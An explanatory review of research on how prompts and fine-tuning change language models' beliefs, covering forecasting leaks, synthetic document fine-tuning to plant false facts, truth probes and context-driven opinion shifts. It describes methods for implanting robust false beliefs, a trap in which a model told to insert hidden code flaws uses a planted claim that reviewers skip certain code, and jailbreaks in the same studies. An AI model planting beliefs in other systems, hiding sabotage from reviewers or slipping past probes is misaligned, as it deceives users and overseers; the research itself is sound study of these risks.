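A prompt can also move a model's apparent cutoff forwards. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-4o when President Biden had met Xi Jinping in 2023. The version they used had a stated cutoff of October 2023, and it replied that there was no public record of a specific meeting. When they put one sentence in the system prompt stating that its knowledge cutoff was November 2023, it correctly answered that the two had met on 15 November at a summit in San Francisco.

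If the model did know this, its earlier denial came from the cutoff it had learned to state, not from ignorance. A researcher who trusted the official cutoff would have counted the meeting as a fair question about the future. But Paleka and colleagues warn that they can't confirm the leak. The press had already discussed a visit by Xi in October, so the model could have guessed the most likely date once the prompt placed November in the past. Testing many events that nobody could have predicted would show whether the model knew or guessed.

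### What leaks do to a backtest

Even a few leaked outcomes can distort a comparison. Suppose a forecaster's true Brier score is 0.20, but it has memorized the outcomes of 10% of the questions and scores 0 on those. Its average falls to 0.18, an improvement as large as the one Halawi and colleagues' system gained from news.

When the difference in scores is smaller, fewer leaks can account for it. *AI forecasting in 2026*, a review of such claims, reports that AIA Forecaster scored 0.108 on past ForecastBench questions, against 0.111 for the superforecasters (lower is better). AIA Forecaster's developers found leaked information in 1.65% of search results. If leaks reduced the score to 0 on 3% of the questions, they would account for the whole lead. One question can involve many search results, so leaks in 1.65% of results could affect more than 3% of questions.

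Search tools leak later information because their date limits are unreliable. Paleka and colleagues searched for pages about Nihon Hidankyo from before October 2024, when it won the Nobel Peace Prize. One result was dated January but mentioned the prize. A search engine's ranking of old pages can also reflect later events. When they searched for "wuhan" with a limit of December 2018, the results prominently featured the city's Institute of Virology, which became famous only in the pandemic.

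A question can also reveal its own answer. Suppose someone in 2025 tests a model on whether Queen Elizabeth would live to be 100. She would have turned 100 in 2026, so if the answer is already known in 2025, it must be no. Paleka and colleagues found that at least 3.8% of the questions in Halawi and colleagues' dataset gave such a clue because they had closed early. They recommend using only questions for which every possible answer could already be known at the time of the test.

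They also suggest leaving a gap of a few months after a model's stated cutoff, or using only events from after its release. Both of the 2026 backtests described above use recent events and limit by date what the models can read. News helped most models in both, so leaks probably don't explain the whole benefit found in earlier studies. But later models will learn about these events in training, so the tests will need new questions.

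Tests on events that haven't happened yet avoid all of these leaks, but they are slow, and nobody can later repeat them under the same conditions. ForecastBench, for example, waits 50 days before adding a system to its main leaderboard. Other researchers train models only on old text. One such model, Talkie, is a "vintage language model from 1930" with 13 billion weights. A tester can ask it about the following decades without telling it to forget them.

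## Facts stated in a prompt compared with facts taught by training

Facts stated in a prompt last for one conversation, while facts taught by training stay in the model's weights. Two overlapping groups with ties to Anthropic compared what models do with facts supplied in each way, first Wang and colleagues and then Slocum and colleagues, both in 2025.

Most of the facts the experimenters used were false. A model that gives 450°F as the temperature for baking a cake almost certainly got it from the experimenters, whereas it could have learned the usual 350°F anywhere.

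Both groups also had practical reasons to want models with false beliefs. Wang and colleagues taught models useless instructions for four dangerous activities, including making the poison ricin. When they used a jailbreak, a prompt designed to defeat safety training, the models almost always gave the useless instructions. A developer could also plant a false belief as a trap, for example that human reviewers never read code below a certain comment, and see whether the model uses it to hide something. Some of these uses may fail if the model only repeats what it was taught, so both groups put much of their effort into testing whether it believed the claim.

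### Three ways to plant a claim

The simplest way to tell a model something it does not know is to state the claim in the system prompt. Slocum and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write 20 prompts that argued for the claim as convincingly as possible, and kept the one that worked best. Pasting in a description of the false fact worked less well.

Weight editing replaces single associations, as in the experiments on a model's current year. Slocum and colleagues used a newer method, AlphaEdit, which changes the object of a sentence. For example, it can replace 350°F with 450°F in "The optimal temperature for cake baking is 350°F". AlphaEdit treats part of the network like a lookup table, with the model's internal activity at the last token of the subject as the key. It adjusts the weights so that this key leads to the new object. To plant a longer story, the researchers split it into single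 sentences and edited each one.

Synthetic document fine-tuning (SDF) imitates the way a model learned its other facts, by reading about them in many places:

1. The researchers prepare a description, several paragraphs long, of a world in which the claim is true, with reasons and consequences. If gravity follows a different law, for instance, the description has to settle whether a year on Earth is still the same length.
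2. A language model lists kinds of document that might mention the claim, such as textbooks and news articles. It then plans particular documents of each kind and writes them.
3. The language model criticises and rewrites each document, removing contradictions and unfilled blanks.
4. The researchers fine-tune the target model on about 40,000 of these documents, training it to predict their text as it did in pre-training.

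Slocum and colleagues added 40,000 ordinary web pages to the training set and put a short marker at the start of each synthetic document. The synthetic documents average about 500 tokens, and one claim takes 20 million tokens in total. Writing them cost about $80 with Claude 3.5 Haiku and $16 with a cheaper OpenAI model.

### The claims that would not take

Wang and colleagues planted twelve false claims, four of each kind.

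| Kind of claim | Examples |
|---|---|
| Event after the model's cutoff | The head of UnitedHealthcare survived the attack on him in December 2024 |
| Event before the cutoff | A Delaware judge upheld Elon Musk's $56 billion pay package at Tesla |
| Egregiously false | Cakes need a 450°F oven and frozen butter; gravity weakens with the cube of distance; the results of sums depend on where one does them |

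After SDF, Claude 3.5 Haiku favoured claims of all three kinds in multiple-choice and open questions. It scored lower on the strictest test, a side-by-side comparison of the true and false accounts. Scores on that test fell from each row of the table to the next, which is consistent with Haiku's rejection of the false law of gravity.

The claims classed as "egregiously false" vary widely in plausibility. The fourth, that astronomers had discovered a new dwarf planet in 2024, is much easier to believe than the claim that arithmetic varies with location.

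Stating the same descriptions in a system prompt worked at least as well as synthetic document finetuning (SDF) for plausible claims, but much worse for egregious ones, which contradicted the most existing knowledge.

In the trap for hidden code, a system prompt told the model to put hidden flaws in users' code, and synthetic document finetuning (SDF) taught it that reviewers ignore code below a certain comment. The model sometimes added the comment to its code, even though it almost always recognised the claim as false in the comparison test. Putting the claim in the system prompt had the same effect, so the trap required neither SDF nor a belief that the model kept on reflection.

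### A bakery's maintenance budget

Slocum and colleagues repeated the comparison with 24 false claims, mostly in Llama 3.3 70B, and also tested weight editing. They planted one claim at a time and sorted the claims by how much of the model's existing knowledge each contradicted.

| Grade | Example | What the model already knows |
|---|---|---|
| Just after the cutoff | Indonesia withdrew its application to join the BRICS group in January 2025 | Nothing that contradicts it |
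| Just before the cutoff | The golfer Dustin Johnson turned down a move to the LIV tour in 2022 | Some reports that contradict it |
| Subtle | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane from the air | Technical knowledge that contradicts it on inspection |
| Egregious | Gravity follows an inverse cube law | Basic science |

The tests for the cake claim, for example, move gradually away from the planted sentence. The first is an open question about baking, which a model can pass by repeating what it learned. The next tests are practical tasks, such as writing software for a smart oven or a web page with a recipe, where the model has to supply a temperature without being asked which one is correct.

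Another test question is about a consequence of the claim, such as the safety rules a commercial bakery needs for hot equipment. The test least directly related to the claim is a Fermi estimate (a rough calculation from several guessed quantities) of, for example, a bakery's maintenance budget. A model that believes the claim should estimate a larger budget, because ovens would wear out sooner if the claim were true.

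Claude Sonnet 4 judged whether each answer fitted the false claim or the true one. The researchers left out answers that did not clearly fit either, so the scores could make an undecided model look more convinced than it was.

Models passed these tests for most claims with both prompting and SDF, though less often for egregious claims in the practical tasks. A planted law of gravity even changed their estimates of how likely astronomers are to find planets around other stars. The SDF result is more surprising because the model had learned the claim only from documents, in a different format from the tasks, and nothing in its context mentioned it. The model also gave the false answers in Spanish, Russian, Arabic and Korean, although every training document was in English.

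Weight editing mostly failed. A sentence such as "The amendment passed by 52% to 48%" is short enough to edit but doesn't identify the amendment. Adding "the 2022 Kansas abortion amendment" identifies it, but AlphaEdit then ties the new fact to the internal activity produced by the whole phrase, and another wording may not produce the same activity. Editing many more versions of each sentence did not reliably help. The comparison is somewhat unfair because the inventors of weight editing designed it to replace single associations, not to install a story several paragraphs long, although most real news is also a story with several connected parts.

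### Facts under challenge

The methods that did equally well on the bakery budget performed differently when the researchers put the models under pressure. In one test, they told the model that it had just learned something false and should answer from common sense and first principles. In another, they gave it a passage that treated the claim as true and asked what was wrong with the passage. In a third, Claude Sonnet 4 argued against the claim over four turns, pointing out contradictions.

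| Test | Claim in the prompt | Claim taught by SDF |
|---|---|---|
| Related tasks and estimates | Mostly used | Mostly used |
| Told to distrust what it learned | Belief fell substantially | Belief fell slightly |
| Asked to find errors in a passage that assumes the claim | Often identified the claim as false | Usually missed it, except for the least plausible claims |
| Debate with a second model | Often gave up the claim | Mostly kept it |

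Models trained by SDF sometimes tried to persuade their opponent that the claim was true, citing supporting details from the invented world. The prompted models also had such details, because their prompts argued for the claim, but they still gave it up.

Slocum and colleagues tested whether a model would recognize planted claims as false if it reasoned for longer. They planted six false claims in Qwen3-32B, a model trained to reason before it answers, and told it to look critically for contradictions. They lengthened its reasoning by asking for up to 30 steps, requesting increasingly rigorous analysis, telling it to think for between five seconds and a working day, and forcing it to use a fixed number of tokens.

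None of these consistently weakened the planted beliefs. When answering a question about cakes, Qwen recalled that 350°F was common advice but still chose 450°F. Models switched between the true and false claims in at most 10% of their reasoning traces, usually towards the truth when the planted claim was egregious and towards the falsehood when it was more plausible.

The test stopped at about 1,200 tokens, roughly two pages of text, because Qwen only repeated itself beyond that. It therefore provides little evidence about models that can think productively for much longer. The researchers suspect that training rewards models for solving problems and gives them little reason to question facts they take for granted. If so, a developer could train a model to question those facts, which might make planted beliefs less secure.

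Size alone has not made models harder to fool. Among open models with 1 to 72 billion weights, the larger ones believed the planted claims at least as much as the smaller ones. The method worked best on the largest of OpenAI's GPT-4.1 models, which were trained on invented conversations instead of documents.

### Why one probe was fooled and another was not

A model could act as if a claim were true while its internal activity marked the claim as false. Both groups looked for this with probes. To build the simplest kind, one records the model's activations on many statements known to be true or false and takes the difference between the two averages:

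$$w = \mu_{\text{true}} - \mu_{\text{false}}.$$

A new statement with activations $a$ then gets the score $w \cdot a$. A high score means that the statement's activations resemble those of the true examples along this direction.

Wang and colleagues built such a probe for Haiku from 200 pairs of correct and incorrect translations between English and Spanish. It correctly classified about 95% of other simple statements, such as which of two numbers is larger. On the planted claims, it tended to mark the false versions as true and the true ones as false. Slocum and colleagues trained a similar probe for Llama on 200 encyclopedia questions. It made the same mistake with both SDF and prompting, on all but the most egregious claims.

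The prompting result is the reason to distrust this probe. The same prompted models often dropped the claims when challenged, so a high probe score did not guarantee a lasting belief. The probe's training examples are a likely explanation. For ordinary statements about cities or translations, the true answer is also what the model would say in that context, so the probe could not learn to tell the two apart. If a system prompt contains arguments for 450°F, a statement giving that temperature fits the context, and that may be enough for a high score.

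Slocum and colleagues therefore trained a second kind of probe, which they call an adversarial probe, on examples that included planted falsehoods. They planted 20 false facts and 20 true ones in a single copy of Llama 3.1 8B and added 20 facts that they had not planted. They trained the probe on 59 of these 60 subjects, labelled by what is actually true, and tested it on the one left out. This tests whether any single direction in the model's activity separates planted falsehoods from truths, even on a subject left out of the probe's training.

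The probe caught most of the false claims. It missed only the most plausible SDF claims: all of those about events after the cutoff and three of the five about events just before it. Because the researchers had also planted true facts, the probe could not succeed just by detecting which facts came from synthetic documents. When they removed the true facts, the probe caught more of the claims about events before the cutoff but still none about events after it.

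If a probe can single out an implanted fact, that does not prove the model disbelieves it. The researchers found that one adversarial probe responded partly to whether a statement resembled a hypothetical scenario and partly to how "normal" it seemed. The synthetic documents used words for surprise and unexpectedness much more often than ordinary web text did, so the probe may have detected their tone rather than the model's disbelief.

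Escaping the probe is also limited evidence, because the probe could only detect a single direction and the model might distinguish the facts in a more complicated way. Wang and colleagues had suggested a harder test, which is to fine-tune the model itself to separate planted beliefs from genuine ones and see whether it succeeds. "Three of five" is also a rough estimate, since there were only five claims about events just before the cutoff.

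### Learning without checking the source

A model reading a document in its context can take into account who wrote it, but training on the document seems to mostly skip that step. Slocum and colleagues rewrote their documents to credit the claims to famous institutions, invented ones or nobody, and the trained models' belief in the claims hardly changed. Replacing technical language with everyday words lowered belief on some tests, though this changed much more of the text than changing the source did.

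The researchers then put a warning at the top of every document saying that it was synthetic and meant to make models believe something false. A longer version pointed out which parts were untrue. The warnings weakened belief in the egregious claims but had little or no effect on belief in the other claims. Still, when the researchers asked whether the documents were trustworthy, the model identified the warning and correctly judged the documents to be false.

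The researchers also taught one version of the model about SDF before planting the claims, by training it on 40,000 paraphrases of Anthropic's own description of the technique. It believed the claims just as much.

The researchers prevented the belief from forming by training the model on conversations in which a system prompt told it to pretend that the claim was true. Once they removed that prompt, the model did not believe the claim. They suggest that this training strengthened the model's ability to play a role without changing its ordinary answers. Putting the same instruction at the top of a document only partly prevented the belief.

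Bayes' rule shows what is wrong with learning in this way. Suppose a single document is only 1.01 times as likely to exist if its claim is true as if it is false. Two thousand independent documents of this kind would multiply the odds by

$$1.01^{2000} \approx 440 \text{ million},$$

which would justify believing almost anything. But all 40,000 documents come from one description written by one team, so together they are worth about as much as a single report. Training is not literally Bayesian updating, yet its results here look like those of a reader who counts every copy as a new witness.

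Models typically began to believe a claim after training on 2,000 to 10,000 documents, and belief in egregious claims kept growing with more documents. For plausible claims, the researchers could repeat a smaller set of documents many times instead. For one egregious claim, the trap about unread code, cutting the number of different documents from 40,000 to 2,000 with the same amount of training reduced belief from 80% to 50% on open questions.

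The probability that the model assigned to a claim beforehand was a good predictor of whether it would come to believe the claim. On most tests, the probability that the untrained model gave the false option in multiple-choice questions accounted for about 60% of the variation between claims. The model's ratings of each claim's plausibility from 1 to 10 accounted for much less.

A model trained only on paraphrases of the original description answered direct questions about as well as one trained on varied documents, but used the claim much less in related reasoning. *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning* (2025) reports that fine-tuned models can fail to reverse a relation they have learned or draw simple logical conclusions from it. For example, a model that has learned who someone's mother is may be unable to name that woman's child. This seems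 to contradict the bakery budget example, but synthetic document finetuning (SDF) may avoid much of the problem because its documents already discuss the claim from many sides and spell out some of the consequences.

### Pretending to believe

In an informal replication, another researcher trained Llama 3.3 70B on 10,000 documents stating that honey spoils, then compared it with a copy that had not had this training but was prompted to pretend to believe the claim. The pretending model scored 100% on all four of the original tests, including the comparison of both accounts. It also stayed at or near 100% when the prompt included the true account or a warning that the model had learned something false. The trained model scored lower. Since a model told to pretend can score this high, a high score on these tests does not show that a model believes the claim.

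Slocum and colleagues ran a similar check and got a different result. The model they told to pretend also did well on direct questions, but it did badly when told to scrutinise its own reasoning. They take this as a sign that SDF models are not merely pretending. The two results may differ because of the exact instructions, since a model told both to pretend and to scrutinise its reasoning has conflicting orders, and the wording can determine which it follows.

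How well prompting compares with training depends heavily on the test. A prompt can look as good as training on 40,000 documents on multiple-choice questions and the bakery budget task, but it looks much worse in a debate. A model that is only pretending to believe the fact can look better than either. Comparisons of methods therefore need to report several tests, along with how a pretending model would score on each.

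One possible way to tell whether a model believes a false claim or is only pretending to is to test it where acting on the claim would hurt a user. A model that is only pretending should stop. The researcher with the honey claim tried this with a false claim about the safety of a poisonous liquid, but training seems to have planted that claim only weakly, so the result was largely inconclusive.

*Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) argues that finding out whether SDF worked is as hard as finding out whether a model believes anything. In both cases, the model may be role-playing, or it may hold a belief in one context but not in another. The paper adds that how much a belief depends on context probably has more to do with its content than with how the model acquired it. The results on gravity and on events after the cutoff fit this view, since the same method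 produced a fragile belief in one case and a robust one in the other.

### When giving up a fact is good judgement

Every claim in the debates was false, so models were right to abandon the claims under pressure, although the terms "belief depth" and "robustness" make doing so sound like a failure. A model told in its prompt that cakes need 450°F responds sensibly if it returns to 350°F after being given good arguments against the claim. The mistake is made by the model trained with synthetic document finetuning (SDF), which keeps defending 450°F with arguments about caramelisation.

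When someone plants a false belief on purpose, it helps if the belief holds up against argument, and Slocum and colleagues chose their tests with such uses in mind. Their results do not show that prompted facts are too weak for ordinary use. Testing that would require stating surprising true facts in a prompt and having a second model argue against them with bad evidence, so that dropping the facts would be a mistake. The results for claims about events after the cutoff come closest, since nothing the model learned in training contradicts them, but the second model was still arguing for the truth.

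*learning new facts can change llm behaviour* describes a partial solution. The experiment used SDF to teach a model about a speculative future event and compared that event with an invented alternative set in 2027, in which a body called the Machine Cognition Consortium decides that language models are not moral persons. Neither version is true or false yet, so a model that keeps believing one of them is not making a factual error. The judge can still measure how plausible the model finds each.

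The distinction between prompting and training is also becoming less clear. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) describes fine-tuning a model once on documents about many different facts, with each fact stated in a special tag at the top. The aim is for the model to treat any new fact in that tag as if it had learned it in pre-training. This worked nearly as well as training on each fact separately on some tests and fell short on others, but belief kept rising as the number of training facts grew. A developer could use such a tag to give a model true new information without retraining it, but anyone else able to write inside the tag could plant a falsehood just as easily, and the model would be less likely to object.

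### Effects on other beliefs

A new fact should change some related beliefs and leave unrelated ones alone. In a small follow-up experiment, a researcher planted three of the egregious claims in Llama 3 models with 3 and 8 billion weights, then used a probe to estimate the probability the models assigned to various statements. The consequences were developments that a claim makes more likely but does not prove, such as changes to school science lessons after the discovery of a dwarf planet. The table gives the average estimates before and after training.

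| Claim | Claim itself, 3B | Consequences, 3B | Claim itself, 8B | Consequences, 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cakes at 450°F | 0.27 → 0.80 | 0.48 → 0.75 | 0.09 → 0.47 | 0.47 → 0.45 |
| New dwarf planet | 0.94 → 0.99 | 0.82 → 0.87 | 0.85 → 0.94 | 0.68 → 0.62 |
| Sums depend on location | 0.68 → 0.89 | 0.64 → 0.74 | 0.40 → 0.94 | 0.44 → 0.60 |

The claim itself always became more probable. In the smaller model, beliefs about the claim's consequences changed to match, but some unrelated beliefs also changed when they should not have. In the larger model, unrelated beliefs changed less, but beliefs about the consequences moved in the right direction for only one of the three claims.

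These probabilities need caution. Before any training, the probe gave the invented dwarf planet a 94% chance of being real in the smaller model, so the opinions it measured were poorly informed. Each set also had only about 20 statements. The cake claim didn't spread in the 8-billion-weight model, but this doesn't contradict the bakery budget. A probe measures the model's reaction to one sentence, whereas a written estimate lets the model work through the connection between ovens and costs, and Llama 3.3 70B is a much larger model.

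The same researcher found that planting falsehoods narrowed the gap between the average probabilities of obvious truths and obvious errors. In the larger model, the gap was 0.88 before training and between 0.67 and 0.78 afterwards. Training on neutral dialogues left it unchanged, but training on mathematical reasoning, with no planted falsehoods, reduced it to 0.75, a larger drop than the cake documents caused. An abrupt change of subject may therefore explain much of the effect.

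Fine-tuning on one subject also makes a model bring it up too often. Slocum and colleagues taught a model that Relyvrio, a drug for the nerve disease ALS, had excellent trial results and unanimous support from regulators. Without precautions, the model could mention the drug in response to a general question about how regulators evaluate treatments for rare diseases. To prevent this, they mixed in ordinary web pages and added the marker. The model learns to associate the subject with the marker, so it raises the subject less often elsewhere. These measures greatly reduced the problem but did not remove it, and models asked whether they held any surprising beliefs often still revealed the planted one.

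### Teaching a model something true

Wang and colleagues tested synthetic document finetuning (SDF) directly with true information. They compared training on real articles about events after the model's cutoff with training on the same amount of synthetic text about those events, and the model learned the news about equally well from either. SDF can therefore teach true facts as well as false ones, and a developer who lacks enough articles about a new event could generate some. By May 2026, Anthropic was using SDF to train Claude, with documents that reflect the principles it wants the model to follow.

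How easily a fact can be taught depends on how plausible it is to the model, not on whether it is true. The researchers picked striking real events, such as the fatal shooting of UnitedHealthcare's chief executive, and invented tamer alternatives, such as his survival. Models that had been taught neither version often chose the tamer one in multiple-choice questions. A surprising truth, such as the capture of Nicolás Maduro, may therefore take more documents to teach than a dull falsehood.

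A model that has learned about recent events through training may still decline to answer questions about them. Untrained models declined about half of the open questions about recent events because they thought the events fell after their cutoff, and models trained with SDF still declined about a fifth. The trained models had learned the new facts but kept the habit of stating an earlier cutoff. A developer who adds facts by training should also update what the model believes about its own cutoff, or state the new date in the prompt.

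For a fact that matters only in the current conversation, a prompt is usually the better choice. It did as well as SDF on practical tasks and estimates when the claim was plausible, it costs almost nothing, and the user can see and correct it. Training makes more sense for facts that will stay true and are needed in many conversations, but that nobody will remember to supply. A league table changes every week, so a model trained on 40,000 documents about this week's table would soon have outdated information.

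A fact taught by training could be difficult to correct in a prompt. When Wang and colleagues put the true account in the system prompt of a model trained on a false one, the model mostly chose the true answers to multiple-choice questions. Its answers to open questions changed much less, and so did its judgment when it compared the two accounts. A fact that was true at the time of training but has since changed might be similarly hard to correct.

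Planting falsehoods could also make models trust people's statements less, including honest ones. Wang and colleagues warn that this may happen if models come to expect people to alter their beliefs. They recommend using SDF cautiously outside research and telling any widely used model that it has undergone SDF, even without saying which facts are false. Such a notice would be honest, but it would give the model a reason to doubt everything it knows without identifying which beliefs to check.

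## Whether new information changes a model's opinions and actions

A model can accept a fact from a prompt or from training without changing any of its opinions, because opinions also depend on values and on how the model weighs the evidence.

Suppose a lower speed limit in a city would save two lives a year and add 400,000 hours a year to driving time. Someone who accepts both figures should support the limit if they value a life at more than 200,000 hours of driving time. If a new study raises the estimate to four lives, the threshold falls to 100,000 hours. The study should change the mind of a person who values a life at 150,000 hours, but not the minds of two others who value it at 50,000 and 500,000, even if all three believe the study completely.

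Whether a model's opinion changes is therefore not enough to show whether it learned the new information. It may have learned the information and kept its opinion, or changed its opinion only because it followed the tone of the text.

### Debates and long books

Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, asked models a question, gave them something to discuss or read, and asked the question again. They define a belief shift as the change

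$$p(y \mid x) \;\to\; p(y \mid x, c),$$

where $x$ is the question, $y$ the answer and $c$ the context that has accumulated in between. For actions the definition is the same, with an action $a$ in place of the answer:

$$p(a \mid x) \;\to\; p(a \mid x, c).$$

An action here is usually a tool call, a request the model writes for software to carry out. For example, a model that says it supports veganism may or may not choose a vegan restaurant from a list. In some tests the researchers only asked the model what it would do. GPT-5-mini then judged which opinion each action implied.

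In the debates, two models argued opposite sides. In the persuasion test, one model spent ten rounds trying to change the other's mind with a set technique, such as supplying facts or appealing to empathy. Both tests used 30 moral dilemmas and 30 requests that some models would fulfil and others refuse.

The reading test used political questions on subjects such as gun control and abortion. The model read up to 80,000 words by or about a conservative or progressive figure, or researched the figure with a search tool. The table gives the percentage of questions on which the model switched sides, first in its stated opinion and then in its action. The persuasion column gives results for the technique of supplying facts.

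| Model | Debate | Persuasion | Reading | Research |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 54.7 / 40.6 | 72.7 / 43.3 | 13.5 / 10.1 | 1.7 / 9.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 24.9 / 40.0 | 27.2 / 37.8 | 18.4 / 17.8 | 10.6 / 14.9 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 44.4 / 23.9 | 37.8 / 25.0 | 12.2 / 9.1 | 10.1 / 8.1 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 24.4 / 17.8 | 24.4 / 19.4 | 6.7 / 15.6 | 5.3 / 10.8 |
| Grok 4 | – | – | 27.2 / 23.3 | 10.8 / 24.7 |
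| Gemini 2.5 Pro | – | – | 13.0 / 25.6 | 9.5 / 23.6 |

The researchers looked for questions on which models from different companies disagree, and such questions favour the large shifts measured in debate and persuasion. A switch can also mean that a model became more careful. Claude often refused the risky requests, and Geng and colleagues say this made it more likely to convince its opponent that the requests were harmful.

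Doing research changed the model's stated opinions less than reading did, probably because the research tool gave it short excerpts and summaries instead of a whole book.

The models' stated opinions tended to move towards the politics of the text they had read. GPT-5's share of conservative answers rose by 7.2 percentage points after conservative texts and fell by 1.4 points after progressive ones. Geng and colleagues attribute this imbalance to the models' progressive starting point, which leaves more room to move in the conservative direction. This explanation doesn't fit Grok 4. It gave conservative answers to about 41% of the questions at the start, so it also had more room to move in the conservative direction, but it moved 2.2 points that way and 15.2 points in the progressive direction.

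These net movements are much smaller than the percentages in the table. GPT-5 switched sides on 13.5% of questions, but its net movement towards the text averaged only 4.3 points. If both figures cover the same answers, about a third of its switches went against the text, as did about a third of Grok 4's. A conservative book seems unlikely to teach a model anything that would make it more progressive on gun control, so some of these switches are probably ordinary variation between answers, which the main results don't measure separately.

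### Whether actions follow opinions

Geng and colleagues describe the shifts in opinion and action as aligned in one place and partly misaligned in another. After a debate, GPT-5 changed its opinion on 54.7% of questions and its action on 40.6%. We can't tell from these totals which description is right. It is possible that every changed action came with a changed opinion, and also possible that none did, since the two figures add up to less than 100%.

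In other cases, models changed their actions more often than their stated opinions. Claude changed its action on 40.0% of questions after a debate but its opinion on only 24.9%. If the questions were the same, it changed its action but not its stated opinion on at least 15% of them. After doing research, GPT-5 changed about a tenth of its actions but hardly any of its opinions.

The persuasion technique also affected GPT-5's opinions more than its actions. Depending on the technique, the model changed 61% to 73% of its opinions and 40% to 44% of its actions. In longer conversations, opinions mostly changed in the early rounds, while actions kept changing.

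A company that tests only what its model says about an issue could therefore miss a change in what the model does. But some of the gap between opinion and action may be error in measuring the action. A model's choice between two invented tools can depend on their names or on the task, and the judge has to infer a political position from it.

### Learning or suggestibility

A model learns from a text if the reasons in the text change its answer by an amount they justify. It is suggestible if something else changes its answer, such as the text's mood or the mere mention of an option. Comparing answers before and after the model reads the text can't distinguish learning from suggestibility, but some controls can.

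| Control | If the model learns | If the model is suggestible |
|---|---|---|
| Irrelevant text of the same length | The answer stays the same | The answer may change |
| Equally good evidence for both sides | The answer changes little | The answer may follow one side, for instance the one that came first |
| The same evidence in reverse order | The answer is the same as before | The answer may depend on the order |

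The experimenter also needs a baseline of repeated fresh conversations with nothing added, since answers vary between conversations anyway.

Reversing the order of the evidence works as a control because the product of the likelihood ratios is the same in any order. *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (2026) uses this in a test that moves one strong piece of evidence to different positions among ten. The effect of position depended on whether the model wrote out its reasoning, which should make no difference to a settled belief.

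*Rational Synthesizers or Heuristic Followers?* (2026) tests models on balanced evidence and reverses the order in which it appears. Models kept their original belief more often when the evidence supporting it came first. Paraphrases of one document also persuaded them nearly as well as separate documents, although a paraphrase adds no evidence. Letting the models reason before answering changed little, and the reasoning often seemed to justify a belief that the context had already produced.

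In a different check, Geng and colleagues blanked out the sentences in each book that were closest in meaning to a survey question, up to 200 of them. With the full conservative texts, Grok 4 had switched its answers on 90% of a smaller set of questions. With those sentences removed, it still switched on 83 to 90%. The researchers conclude that a text's general outlook matters more than what it says on the topic. But when Grok 4 read only the topical sentences, it switched on 77 to 90%, so those sentences had nearly the same effect by themselves. A long book repeats its outlook many times, and either the topical sentences or the rest of the text may be enough to change the answers. DeepSeek's results varied by a few answers with no clear pattern.

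### Reports, reviews and greeting cards

Zheng, Tian and Rizoiu made the most thorough use of controls in *Reading Too Much into Context* (September 2026). They gave models a short text and then a decision to make, and compared the models' choices with those made without the text.

In one task, an arts centre has a new way of folding greeting cards and can try it on ten sets or use it on all eighty. Before the question, the model read one of two versions of an invented insurer's report about workshops and farms. In one version, new procedures often failed after a promising start, and in the other they kept working. Across 24 such tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol chose the less cautious option 50% of the time with no report, under 1% after the reports of failure and 67% after the reports of success. For Claude Opus 4.7, the figures were 41%, under 1% and 83%.

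A report that new procedures often fail late is weak evidence about any new procedure, including one for folding cards, so some change in the models' answers is reasonable. It hardly justifies a fall from 50% to almost zero, particularly as the report includes a warning that it is not evidence about other workplaces. The commercial models had to answer A or B with their reasoning switched off, so they could not explain or qualify the choice. Reasoning may not have helped, since it increased the effect of the positive reports in Qwen3-32B, the one open model that the researchers tested with and without it.

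Another experiment used real Reddit posts, with neutral text as a control. Five open models made choices such as whether a fictional person should buy a home or keep renting. Replacing a post favouring one option with a post favouring the other changed the probability of choosing an option by 56 percentage points on housing, 40 on energy and 28 on working from home. Neutral posts, whether about the same subject or an unrelated one such as baking, mostly changed it by less than 3 points, but neutral text about work raised the preference for remote work by 8 points.

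The content of the posts therefore caused most of the shift, not just the extra text. But the posts only described what their writers liked. If one person loves calling the landlord about a broken washing machine, that is little evidence about whether someone else should rent, so the shift is closer to suggestion than to learning.

Shopping tasks give the clearest result because they have a right answer. The model had to find the cheapest product that met a list of requirements, such as a charger of at least 65 watts. Zheng and colleagues added customer reviews about packaging or the tone of customer service, neither of which was on the list. These reviews more than doubled the probability that the model chose the wrong product.

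Reviews that criticised the wrong product made models 17 points more likely to choose it, almost as much as reviews that praised it (19 points). The arguments in a critical review cannot explain this increase, and the models seem to have favoured whichever product the text mentioned.

Asking the models to evaluate the material critically reduced the effect of the reports of failure by about 37%. But the instruction also made the models more cautious when they had read no report, and this lower starting point left less room for a report to push their answers down. Measuring only the size of the shift would therefore overstate how much their judgement improved.

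### Uncertain opinions move most

A model's own earlier answers can also influence its later ones. In *AMEL*, Temkit (2026) had twelve models judge computer code, forum comments and meals. The models judged each item in a fresh conversation and again after 5 to 50 other judgements that were mostly "yes", mostly "no" or evenly mixed.

A one-sided history of earlier judgements moved the verdict by about 5 percentage points on average. The effect was about twice as large on items where the model's answers had varied in fresh conversations. Fifty earlier judgements had no more effect than five, and the position of the one-sided judgements in the conversation made no difference. Even a balanced history pushed the models towards "no". About 7% of the replies gave no clear verdict, and the overall effect nearly disappears under the least favourable assumption about those replies.

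Uncertainty also affects how models respond to arguments. In *Measuring Opinion Bias and Sycophancy via LLM-based Persuasion* (2026), one model tried to persuade another. When the listener had no opinion, the strongest persuader did only 6.3 percentage points better than the weakest, so almost any sustained argument worked. When the listener already had one, success depended much more on the quality of the argument. This is some evidence of learning, since a purely suggestible model would be persuaded by good and bad arguments alike.

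*Can One-sided Arguments Lead to Response Change in Large Language Models?* (2026) reports that most negative or neutral opinions stayed negative or neutral after models read arguments for one side. The result depended on whether the researchers asked the model to answer "yes" or "no" or to say whether it agreed, and on whether they presented the arguments as something the model had already agreed with.

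Human reactions are not a simple standard for how much a model should change its opinion. *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* (2026) asked eight models whether particular replies to a post would change the view in it, and their judgements often differed from people's. The difference depended on how the argument was written and what strategy it used, but not on the type of claim.

These experiments make it likely that suggestion accounts for part of the shifts that Geng and colleagues measured, but they do not show how large that part is. None of them repeats the reading test with an unrelated book of the same length, or with a conservative and a progressive book together.

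### Training on opinions

Training can permanently change a model's opinions. *Understanding LLM generalization through fine-tuning*, a study for the machine-learning conference ICML 2026, compares two kinds of training. In one, the researchers fine-tuned models on conversations that expressed liberal or conservative beliefs. The models' views shifted most on direct political questions and less on questions further from the training topics, but the training still affected a later task that measures gender bias.

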